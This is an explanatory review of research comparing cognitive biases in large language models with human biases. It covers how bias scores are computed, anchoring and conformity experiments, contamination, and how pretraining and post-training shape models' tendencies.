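# Human-like and human-unlike behaviour in language models: learned tendencies, biases and the effect of context

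## What is compared, and how a bias is measured

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that produce text in response to text. People now use them for advice and decisions as well as for writing. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm, such as logic, probability theory or consistent preference. Psychologists have catalogued such biases in people since the early 1970s, often with short written problems. Language models can answer these problems too, so researchers have tried many of the classic experiments on them, and the models often make the same mistakes as people. Researchers disagree about how much further the similarity goes.

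A natural summary of the likeness is that people and models both apply patterns they have learned, both end up biased, and both can admit a bias and revise a view when someone tells them more. That sentence bundles four claims, and each needs its own test:

- Origin: whether the tendencies come from learning, and from a similar kind of learning.
- Appearance: whether the same biases show up in the answers, in the same direction and at a similar size.
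- Acknowledgement: whether what a person or model reports about a bias matches how that person or model behaves.
- Revision: whether new information changes the answer, and by the right amount.

Success on one comparison does not guarantee success on the others. A model could give the same wrong answer as most people for reasons specific to its training. Its output could also include a fluent admission of a bias that no test can find, or an admission of a bias that the model then continues to show.

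### Weights and context

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, write this as a probability distribution P(· | c) over a vocabulary V, where c = (w₁, …, wₜ) is the text so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Because each token is drawn at random, the same question can get different answers, so experimenters either ask it many times or always choose the most likely token.

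The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts in stages. Pretraining runs the model over a huge body of text and changes the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model by showing it examples of instructions with good answers and rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. A bias could enter at either stage, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports training experiments that test which stage matters more.

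In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed while it answers. Information specific to the occasion reaches it through the context, which is everything the model is given, including instructions, the conversation so far, stored notes about the user, and documents. A learned tendency, meaning a regular way of responding that comes from learning, is stored in the weights, while a user's correction is part of the context. When a model changes its answer after a correction, its context has changed but its weights have not, whereas a person who changes their mind has usually learned something. The word "revise" obscures this difference because it is used for both.

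### Three senses of "bias"

Researchers use the word "bias" in three ways. It can mean a departure from a norm that determines the right answer. For example, someone who thinks that five heads in a row make tails more likely has broken a rule of probability, and anyone can compute the correct figure. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines model bias in this sense for its benchmark.

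"Bias" can also mean the influence of a feature that should not matter. Itzhak and colleagues give the example of a model that prefers a medical treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". This sense of the word is convenient for experiments because the two descriptions are equivalent, so a researcher can detect the bias without knowing whether the treatment is a good idea.

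Finally, social bias is a systematic difference in how people are treated according to the group they belong to. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes a test in which models judged speakers who said the same things in either African American English or Standard American English. Several widely used models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English lower-status jobs, convict them and sentence them to death.

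Dialect also should not affect a verdict, so the senses of bias overlap. But a budget that drifts towards an arbitrary number is biased without treating any group unfairly, and a lender whose forecasts are accurate on average may still treat some group unfairly.

### The bias score

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) measures 30 biases, such as anchoring and stereotyping, on one scale. Each test uses two nearly identical prompts, a neutral control and a treatment that adds the element that might bias the answer.

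Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number seen earlier. In an example from Itzhak and colleagues, the model must answer as a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company who is deciding what share of the testing equipment to give to a new protocol. The options run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The control prompt contains only the question of which level to choose. The treatment prompt adds a question before it: "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?"

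In its usual form the score is

bias score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ is the answer to the control, a₂ is the answer to the treatment, and k is +1 or −1, whichever makes the expected human bias come out positive. The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a model chooses 40% in the control and 60% after the question about 74%. A high anchor should raise the answer, so k is −1, and the score is −1 × (40 − 60) / 60 = 0.33.

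Dividing by the larger answer has odd effects. A rise of 20 points from 10% to 30% scores 0.67, twice as much as the same rise from 40% to 60%. And if the control answer is 90% and the anchored answer 70%, the score is −0.22, although the answer has moved towards 74. The full formula of Malberg and colleagues can deal with such cases, because it replaces each answer with its distance from a reference point y:

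bias score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here are the three invented cases under both versions, with the anchor as the reference point and k = +1 in the last column.

| Control answer | Answer after the 74% question | Usual score | Score by distance from 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 70% | −0.22 | 0.75 |

The cases rank in opposite order in the two columns, so a bias score means little unless you know which version produced it, and comparing the sizes of different biases on this scale is risky.

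A single pair of answers is weak evidence of a bias, because chance alone produces large scores in both directions. It takes many scenarios to show a tendency. Malberg and colleagues ran 30,000 tests on 20 models, and added a dummy that picked options at random. The dummy's scores averaged about zero, but their absolute values averaged 0.54, higher than any real model's.

A positive average shows that the number 74 influenced the answers. It is harder to tell whether the influence was a mistake, since someone who asks whether you intend to go above 74% may be hinting at what is normal. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, encountered this problem with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The anchor had no effect on the model's estimates of general-knowledge quantities, but the model more or less repeated the anchor when estimating invented ones. People fall in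 between, at about 0.49 on an index where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the estimate follows the anchor completely. Bose grants that the model may have been rational to use the anchor for the invented quantities, since it had no other information about them.

### Correct, human-like, or neither

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) classes each answer as rational, human-like or neither. This shows whether an answer resembles a person's, which a score for one bias does not. The standard for a rational answer is expected utility theory for preferences and Bayes' law for beliefs. One of the problems, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, has two separate choices. In the first, you have received $1,000 and choose between a 50% chance of another $1,000 (A) and a certain $500 (B). In the second, you have received $2,000 and choose between a 50%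 chance of losing $1,000 (C) and a certain loss of $500 (D).

Counting the total money you end up with, A and C are the same gamble, with an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. B and D both leave you with $1,500 for sure. A consistent chooser therefore takes either B and D or A and C. Most people take B and then C, playing safe with gains and gambling with losses, and a model that does the same gives the human-like answer. A model that takes A and then D is just as inconsistent, but most people don't choose that way, so its answer is classed as "neither". Scoring answers only as right or wrong would not have separated this error from the human one.

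Bini and colleagues use "human-like" only for mistakes. In the broader sense, a response is human-like if it matches what most people answer in the same experiment, right or wrong. The term describes only behaviour. The broader sense also suits questions with no correct answer, such as how much blame somebody deserves. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments, mostly on such questions, and computed R², the squared correlation between each model's average responses and people's. The best model reached 0.59 on the text experiments. Two halves of the human sample agreed at 0.93.

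### Why a matching answer does not show a matching cause

Even a perfect match between a model's answers and people's would not show why the model answered as it did. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant says which of three lines matches a reference line, after several people working for the experimenter have all named the same wrong one. About a third of participants go along with the group. When a model does the same, Bose sees at least three possible explanations. The model may be susceptible to something like social pressure. It may have recognised a famous experiment and behaved as subjects in it are supposed to. Or it may be reproducing published results from its training text.

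The last two possibilities arise because the test, or its outcome, was in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. This is the normal situation for language models. A psychologist would have a similar problem if they ran Asch's study on students who had just attended a lecture about it.

To separate the explanations, Bose ran the task with and without the experiment's name in the instructions, and with either the textbook lines or invented strings of symbols. Five scripted participants gave the wrong answer before the model answered. Without the name, gpt-oss-120B never conformed. With the name, it conformed in 83.3% of the critical trials on the textbook version and 39.2% on the invented one. In transcripts of the conforming answers, the model gave the correct line and then overrode it. Two models from Meta's Llama family barely conformed with or without the name.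 When the instructions named the experiment and also described the larger Llama as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, it conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines and 3.8% with symbols, as we would expect if it were recalling one particular experiment.

An experimenter who had run only the textbook version, with the experiment named, would have reported a strong human bias in gpt-oss-120B. But the result does not prove that the model recognised the experiment. The word "conformity" in the name "Asch conformity experiment" may have acted as an instruction, and Bose has not yet tried giving the model a wrong name for the experiment.

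Other evidence on contamination is mixed. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on a standard knowledge exam falls when the questions are reworded, and falls most in the subjects whose questions had leaked most widely online. Wu and colleagues asked models to name the source paper from the experimental materials alone. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the exact title in 29 of 175 cases, and how close its answers came to the correct title had no significant relation to how well it matched the human data (r = 0.108). However, a model could have learned an effect without being able to name the paper. Contamination therefore seems to be a serious threat to results from the most famous experiments and a smaller threat to results from the many obscure ones.

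### Inheritance or a different process

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue strongly for likeness, writing that language models "have indeed acquired the many biases of the species that created them". Their commentary, which draws on other people's experiments, claims that these biases are often covert, are stronger than the human originals, grow from one generation of models to the next, and pass back to the people who use the models. They also argue that post-training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association in place, much as people who sincerely reject prejudice may still act on it. They call for a public register of model biases and for standards that tighten over time.

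They reject the reply that models merely mirror their data, partly because some model biases have no evident human source. For instance, models prefer text by other models to text by people, and can develop biases towards made-up groups. This is a fair objection to that reply, but it also counts against the claim that models inherit their biases from people, since a bias can't be inherited from people if it has no human source.

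Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that even when a model's output agrees with a person's, "the underlying epistemic procedure is fundamentally different". They divide human judgement into seven stages and find a "fault line" at each: grounding in perception, parsing of situations, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (the monitoring of one's own thinking) and value. A person judges with a body, memories and something at stake, whereas a model, on their account, continues text according to learned probabilities, and what looks like its conclusion is only the point where it stopped generating text. Some of their claims are sweeping, such as that models "lack metacognition entirely". They argue mostly from how models are built, but the task of predicting the next token does not by itself show what computations a model uses to do it well.

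The two positions conflict less than their tone suggests, since one is mainly about a model's answers and the other about the process that produces them. They do disagree about where a bias comes from and what it means for a model to acknowledge it. If models cannot monitor themselves, a model's admission of bias is just another piece of likely text, and the comparison with the sincere but prejudiced person fails.

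*Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, accepts their warning that fluent text can be mistaken for knowledge. But it objects that they compare a complete person, with a history, relationships and institutions, to a bare model, considered apart from the training that formed it, the instructions and retrieved documents that constrain it, and the people who use its output. The objection is a good one, and it also applies to careless claims that models are like people. A model's answers should be compared with people's answers to the same question, and its training with the learning that formed those people.

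## Where learned tendencies come from

Developers train a language model in stages, and it can pick up a tendency at any of them. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of what people write, including their mistakes. If writers usually follow "a 90% survival rate" with approval and "a 10% mortality rate" with alarm, pretraining will push the model towards the same reactions.

Models are next trained on instruction data. People wrote many of the example answers in these data, so the writers' biases could enter here too. Human ratings can even create a tendency that is rare in human writing. For example, if raters prefer long answers, the model's answers will get longer.

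Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching the correct answer after writing out its steps, often in mathematics or programming, where software can check the answer. The model is rewarded for a correct answer even when most people would answer differently. This stage should therefore work against biases that lead to wrong answers, at least on problems like those used in training.

### Habit, shortcuts, motives and culture

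Psychologists trace human biases to several sources, including habit. A response that people have practised many times can become automatic, and they then give it where it does not fit. Habit is probably the closest human counterpart to pretraining, in which models also learn frequent patterns most strongly.

Another source of learned tendencies is the use of shortcuts, because time and memory are limited. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a time limit made people more prone to it. But time pressure cannot be the whole explanation, since people also show belief bias when they take their time and reason aloud. A language model is not under time pressure, but it has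 a fixed amount of computation for each token, and writing a chain of thought gives it more computation in total.

People's tendencies can also come from motives. Crediting their successes to talent and their failures to bad luck, for example, lets people keep a flattering picture of themselves. A model has no obvious stake in flattering itself, though training on human ratings can build the raters' motives into its answers. Finally, people absorb tendencies from their culture, much of it through language. Models closely resemble people in this respect because their training text is a record of culture. However, a large model trains on far more text than anyone could read, and a child learns by acting as well as by listening.

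### Swapping the instruction data

To find out which stage of training determines a model's biases, Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data between models, a design they call cross-tuning. The most direct test would be to pretrain the same model on different texts and then give every copy the same instruction data, but they judged this too expensive.

Researchers started with two base models whose training data are public, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. To turn OLMo into an assistant, its developers had trained it on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's developers had used Flan, a much larger collection of over 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The resulting assistants had some opposite biases. On logically valid arguments, OLMo's assistant scored −0.32 for belief bias, the opposite direction from humans, and T5's scored 0.50.

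Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds. A seed determines the order of the training examples and some of the starting weights, so differences between seeds show how much results vary by chance. To save computing power, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested the twelve resulting models on 32 biases.

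Scores for individual biases varied considerably by chance. Three OLMo models with the same Tulu-2 training but different random seeds scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias, the tendency to give bad information more weight than good. Averages over the seeds were steadier, but they correlated only moderately with the original assistants' scores (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

To compare whole patterns, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in 32-dimensional space, where models with similar biases lie close together. They grouped the points by base model and, separately, by instruction data, and measured how well each grouping separated them. One of their measures, the silhouette score, compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no separation. Grouping by base model gave 0.104,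 grouping by instruction data 0.028 and grouping at random 0.014. A clustering algorithm given no information about training also reached 0.104, and its two groups almost matched the grouping by base model.

Four of the 32 biases, averaged over seeds, show what this means in practice:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
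| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect, hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were) and belief bias vary with the base model. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, varies with the instruction data instead, but this could be chance because there were only three seeds per cell.

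Itzhak and colleagues explain the grouping by proposing that pretraining leaves a latent bias in the weights, and that later training mostly affects how strongly it shows. The base models fit this explanation, since they scored between −0.03 and 0.09 on the three biases reported for them, and their scores moved apart only after instruction training. But the base models may have scored low simply because they could not answer questions in the required form. On a standard four-option exam, they got 28.6% and 23.0% right, about what guessing would give.

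The separation by base model is also weak in absolute terms, since 0.104 is close to 0. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, and the experiment cannot show which difference determined the pattern. The same grouping appeared in six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, so it is unlikely to be specific to OLMo and T5. The experiment did not swap human ratings or reasoning training, so the result applies only to instruction data.

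### What post-training does to the fit with people

Cross-tuning compares models with one another, whereas *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares them with people. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of experimental sessions with 208,021 participants, who gave 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, the participant sees strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and presses one key for English words and another for everything else. The transcript contains the instructions, each string and each key press.

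To score a model, Binz and colleagues gave it the transcript up to a response and looked up the probability p that it assigned to what the participant actually did. The score is the negative log-likelihood:

score = −ln p, averaged over all responses

A model scores 0 if it gives a person's actual response a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1, so lower is better. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, equivalent to giving every actual response a probability of 0.21. This probability is low partly because some of the tasks, such as free word association, have a huge number of possible responses. To score well, a model has to predict people's errors as well as their correct answers, and get the frequency of those errors right.

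The base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every pairing, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Binz and colleagues measured the difference in each experiment using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The base models' average advantage across experiments was 0.11 over instruction-tuned models, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over vision models, which can also process images.

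These effects are small. By a common convention, even d = 0.2 counts as small. If the scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.14 means that a randomly chosen score from the reasoning model is worse than a randomly chosen score from the base model about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The paper's title is right about the direction of the change, but post-training does not make a human-like model completely unlike humans. The result is convincing mainly because it is so consistent.

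The gap between base models and assistants also seems to be growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it averaged 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so a wider gap does not necessarily mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones.

One possible explanation is that post-trained models are just overconfident. If 70% of people pick option A, a model that gives A a probability of 70% scores 0.61 on average (lower is better), while a model that gives A 99% scores 1.39, because it is penalised heavily for the 30% who pick B. Both models still rank A first, so both correctly predict what 70% of people choose. If overconfidence were the only problem, post-trained models would match people's actual choices at least as often as base models do. Binz and colleagues checked this on the experiments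 with a fixed set of options and found that post-trained models matched people's choices less often. Overconfidence may still explain part of their worse scores.

The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models, as models of human language, pick up people's reasoning heuristics, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They did not test this explanation directly. Persona prompting, which here meant telling the model the participant's age, nationality and similar facts, did little to improve the predictions.

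Further training can also make a model more human-like, as it did with Centaur. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. Its training data were the predecessor of Psych-201, with about 60,000 participants, 160 tasks and more than 10 million trials. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's fit to people on tasks outside its training set had improved by an average of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). That is twice the average loss from reasoning training. The loss therefore seems to come from what developers currently train assistants to do, rather than from further training itself.

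Centaur's makers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, but toned down that claim on publication. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, accepts that it predicts behaviour better than the best specialised models of each task, but calls it "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* also objects to treating successful prediction as a sign of shared mechanisms. Both objections seem right. Centaur was trained on millions of human choices, so its success shows that those choices are predictable but is little evidence of how people make them.

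### Why the two results are compatible

Itzhak and colleagues and Binz and colleagues measured different things, which is why post-training seems to hardly matter in the first study but to matter in the second. Itzhak and colleagues asked what determines the pattern of a model's biases, and they used no human answers beyond the expected direction of each bias. If people were added to their 32-dimensional space as one more point, post-training could move every model a short distance away from that point and still leave models with the same base close together.

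A model can fit human behaviour less well without becoming less biased. Psych-201 includes tests of memory and brightness perception as well as reasoning. Even on a reasoning task, a model can lose fit either by becoming more rational or by making mistakes that people don't make.

OLMo-7B and T5-11B are also old by now, and the instruction data came from the same period. In the Qwen family, the effect of post-training was close to zero in Qwen2 and several times larger in Qwen3.5. Cross-tuning with current methods, including training on ratings and reasoning, might well show that tendencies depend less on the base model.

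### Imitation or shared principles

If biases come largely from pretraining, pretraining could still produce them in two ways. In The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, the cognitive scientist Jake Russin explains that models are trained to predict human language, which rewards them for mimicking human thought. A model may behave like a person because of "shared fundamental principles" of learning, or it may only have learned to imitate people.

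*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) reports an experiment in which people and language models had to work out a hidden rule, such as "blue or a triangle", from feedback on their guesses. The language models resembled people more closely than rival computational models did, in both their errors and their successes. David Badre, a cognitive scientist who was not involved, takes this as a sign that the networks rely on "similar underlying computations". His interpretation goes further than the evidence. Roman Feiman, one of the experimenters, notes that contamination is hard to rule out.

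One way around the problem is to remove human text altogether. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a network of about 10 million weights, tiny by current standards, on a million made-up equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. These are the sums that a rational gambler would need in order to compute the expected value of a gamble A:

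EV(A) = Σ pᵢ × xᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and xᵢ is its payoff. The network, Arithmetic-GPT, never saw a sentence or a human choice.

Zhu and colleagues then extracted the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent its input, for pairs of gambles. A regression on these embeddings explained 70.8% of the variance in people's choices in a large dataset. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, explained 51.5%. Embeddings from an untrained copy of the network explained only 21.0%, so training contributed most of the fit.

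The embeddings were also distorted in human-like ways. Differences between probabilities were more compressed near 0.5 than near 0 or 1, and losses counted 1.4 times as much as gains (the usual estimate for people is about 2.25). These distortions were clearest when the numbers in the equations appeared about as often as they do in everyday life, with many small amounts and few large ones. With evenly spread numbers, the regression did almost as well, at 69.3%, but the distortions were less human-like.

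This is good evidence that human-like distortions can arise without human text to copy, but it has two limits. The regression was fitted to human choices, so the network supplied only a representation and made no biased decisions itself. Some human influence also remained, because Zhu and colleagues took their everyday frequencies from English expressions for probability and from payments out of British bank accounts. Large language models may also acquire the same biases by copying the many examples available to them.

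### Learning from context and learning in weights

The case for shared principles is stronger where people and networks learn the same material from scratch. Networks can do this in two ways. Learning in weights happens slowly, as errors change the weights over many examples. Learning from context leaves the weights fixed. For example, given "strawberry → red, banana → yellow, plum →", a trained model can continue with "purple". The nearest human counterparts are slow learning through practice and quick reasoning with what we hold in working memory.

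Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave the same task to 530 people and to small transformers, the type of network behind language models. A learner saw a picture in the middle of a ring of pictures and numbers, and had to give the right number. Learners could succeed by memorising which number belonged to which picture, or by discovering that the answer was always three places clockwise from the picture's copy in the ring.

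The experimenters varied how often each picture appeared, making the frequency of the m-th most common picture proportional to 1/mᵅ. At α = 0 all pictures were equally common, while at α = 4 one picture accounted for 92% of the trials. People who trained at α = 0 found the rule and scored 85.7% on new pictures, but only 7.3% when they had to answer from memory, where guessing gives 10%. People who trained at α = 4 scored 17.0% on new pictures and 97.4% from memory. The transformers showed the same reversal, and both people and transformers switched at around α = 1. When memory and the ring indicated different answers, learners with repetitive training mostly followed memory. The networks could not have copied this simple learned bias from people, because they had trained only on this task.

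Transformers and people responded similarly to the frequency of examples, but they did not learn in the same way. With a suitable mixture of repeated and varied pictures, 62% of the transformers and 34% of the people learned both strategies. People who saw the varied pictures first learned the rule better than people who saw them last, and remembered the repeated pictures equally well. Transformers trained in the same order forgot the rule once the repeated pictures began.

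Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) found a related trade-off in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*. When a network solves a task from context, it makes few errors, so its weights barely change. People similarly learn faster when they can hold the material in working memory, but remember it less well afterwards. Like people in earlier experiments, the network also learned categories that follow a simple rule better when the examples came in blocks, and categories without one better when the examples were mixed. However, the network preferred blocks because the researchers had prepared it with rule-based tasks in blocks.

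Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also did better with blocks, without any such preparation. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) concede in an earlier version of the work, *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, that they cannot tell whether the human preference comes from the architecture of the brain or from the statistics of the environment. They add that features of the brain may shape the language people produce, and so the text models learn from. The two explanations may therefore overlap, since a model that imitates human text could pick up the effects of a limited working memory without having that limit itself.

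The 2026 study by Russin and colleagues is the work closest to a familiar bias. It tested how people and language models reason when stated facts contradict prior knowledge. Human participants read eight statements that ranked nine animals by weight, such as "The horse is heavier than the dog", then said which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. They made more errors when the statements scrambled the real order, especially when the correct answer contradicted that order. Prior knowledge interfered similarly among 22 language models, which were tested on sets such as countries ranked by population. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic, immediate answers were more accurate when the given order matched reality than when it was reversed.

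Small transformers trained only on abstract orderings behaved the same way. One ordering made up a fifth of their training. When the context reversed it, their immediate answers mostly followed the familiar order, but with more reasoning steps they followed the order in the context. In 98 of the 110 combinations, the language models also became more accurate on reversed orders when they had more room to reason. Erasing the direction that encoded the familiar order in the small networks' internal representations removed the bias and left accuracy after reasoning largely intact. So frequent exposure alone can cause this bias, and we know roughly where these networks encode it.

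### An experiment to separate the explanations

Ordinary text contains both the frequencies from which a bias might arise and examples of people showing that bias. An experiment that separates imitation from shared principles has to vary the frequencies and the examples independently. Researchers could test for a bias that does not exist yet by inventing a set of objects ordered by size and pretraining copies of one model on four versions of a text collection. In two versions, the order would appear often and consistently, and in the other two it would keep changing. One version of each kind would also include stories in which characters are told that the order has changed but still answer according to the old one.

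If models acquire such biases by imitation, the bias should appear wherever the stories are present, regardless of the frequencies. But if frequent exposure is enough, the bias should appear wherever the order is consistent, even with no stories to copy. A group of people would learn the same objects without the stories, to test whether the bias takes the same form in people and whether reasoning reduces it in the same way.

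The small transformers in the 2026 study already fill one of the four cells. They were trained on data with a frequent order and no examples of human error, and they became biased. The missing cells would show how much imitation adds when the data contains human errors to imitate. An equivalent experiment for real biases would remove examples of, say, loss aversion from a large model's pretraining text. That would be expensive, and it would be hard to confirm that the filter had caught every example, because people reveal loss aversion in much of what they write about money.

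## Which human biases models share, exaggerate or lack

When researchers give a model a problem designed for people, the model may show the human bias about as strongly as people do, more strongly or not at all. It may also show a bias that people lack. All four outcomes occur, sometimes in the same model. The results date quickly, so it matters which models each experiment used.

### Shared: choices between gambles

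Bini and colleagues put 16 classic questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. They asked each model every question 100 times. The models included a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and a predecessor from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama).

One of the preference questions was the pair of gambles described earlier: $1,000 plus a coin flip to win another $1,000, and $2,000 with a coin flip to lose $1,000. Expected utility theory assigns a utility to each level of total wealth and weights it by its probability. Since the final amounts are the same in both choices, the theory rules out the usual human switch from the certain option to the gamble. Prospect theory explains the switch by assuming that people value gains and losses relative to what they currently have, and that each extra dollar matters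 less than the one before. Suppose the value of a gain is its square root. The certain $500 is then worth √500 = 22.4, and an even chance of $1,000 is worth ½ × √1,000 = 15.8, so people prefer the certain gain. For losses the values are −22.4 and −15.8, so they prefer the gamble.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the usual human pair of answers in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B chose the certain option both times in all 100 runs. The table shows the percentage of human-like answers from the four large models on all six preference questions.

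| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired gamble | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Loss aversion | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Probability weighting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow framing | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

Probability weighting means treating small chances as if they were larger, and narrow framing means making a decision without considering related ones. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Hyperbolic discounting is impatience that is strongest when a reward is available immediately. Only ambiguity aversion appeared in all four models, and none gave the human answer on probability weighting.

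"Human-like" here means the most common answer in older studies of people. People would have split on most of these questions, but many of the models gave the same answer every time, so they matched the majority without reproducing the variety of human answers. The "rational" category is also narrow, because Bini and colleagues count a model as rational on the paired gamble only if it chooses the safe option both times, although gambling both times is just as consistent.

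Newer and larger models gave fewer rational answers to the preference questions. Compared with their predecessors, the large models were 23 percentage points less likely to give a rational answer and 27 points more likely to give a human-like one. Compared with smaller versions of the same models, they were 33 points less likely to give a rational answer. They were 22 points more likely to give a human-like one, but with only six questions that difference was not statistically significant.

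In a related task, models saw price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of 1,000 monetary units to invest in each. People in an earlier experiment had invested more when the most eye-catching movements on the chart were good ones. Bini and colleagues found that larger models were closer to people in this respect than smaller models, whose investments depended on eye-catching returns either hardly at all or in the opposite direction. Adding up the regression coefficients for the large models gives a dependence of about −0.002 for GPT-4, −0.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and +0.017 for Claude 3 Opus, so only Claude's was in the same direction as people's.

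### Anchoring depends on what the model knows

Anchoring is probably the best-supported shared bias in more recent models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models from four developers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. An irrelevant number pulled every model's answers towards it. The average shift was 16% of the scale's length, or between one and two steps on an eleven-option scale.

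Bini and colleagues tested anchoring with a factual question, and the models' results differed. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro ignored the anchor in every run, Llama 3 70B always followed it, and Claude 3 Opus followed it in 57% of runs. A model that has learned the fact has little reason to rely on the anchor, but no learned fact gives the right share of a budget for an imaginary company. This fits Bose's finding, described earlier, that anchors moved gpt-oss-120B's answers only on invented quantities. Testing a model with a single famous question can therefore miss a bias that it shows in ordinary decisions.

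### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by beginning the prompt with a sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over the twelve models, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the evidence for the second increase is weak. Telling the models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors lowered the share on preference questions by 3.9 points. These effects are modest, given that the large models gave human-like answers to many of the preference questions nearly every time.

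Giving the models more help did not make their answers more rational. On the three questions drawn from prospect theory, Bini and colleagues added a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility, which made no reliable difference. They also tried a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. With the summary, rational answers were 29 points lower than with the investor sentence alone, and human-like answers were 20 points higher.

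Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra text overloaded the models. Alternatively, describing a bias may prompt a model to produce it, as naming Asch's experiment may have prompted gpt-oss-120B to conform. Testing the models with an equally long summary of an unrelated subject would help to separate these explanations, because it should do similar damage if overload is the problem.

### What a rate of biased answers means

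In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on eight biases. They wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, varied the details and the amount of context, and collected 2.8 million responses. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

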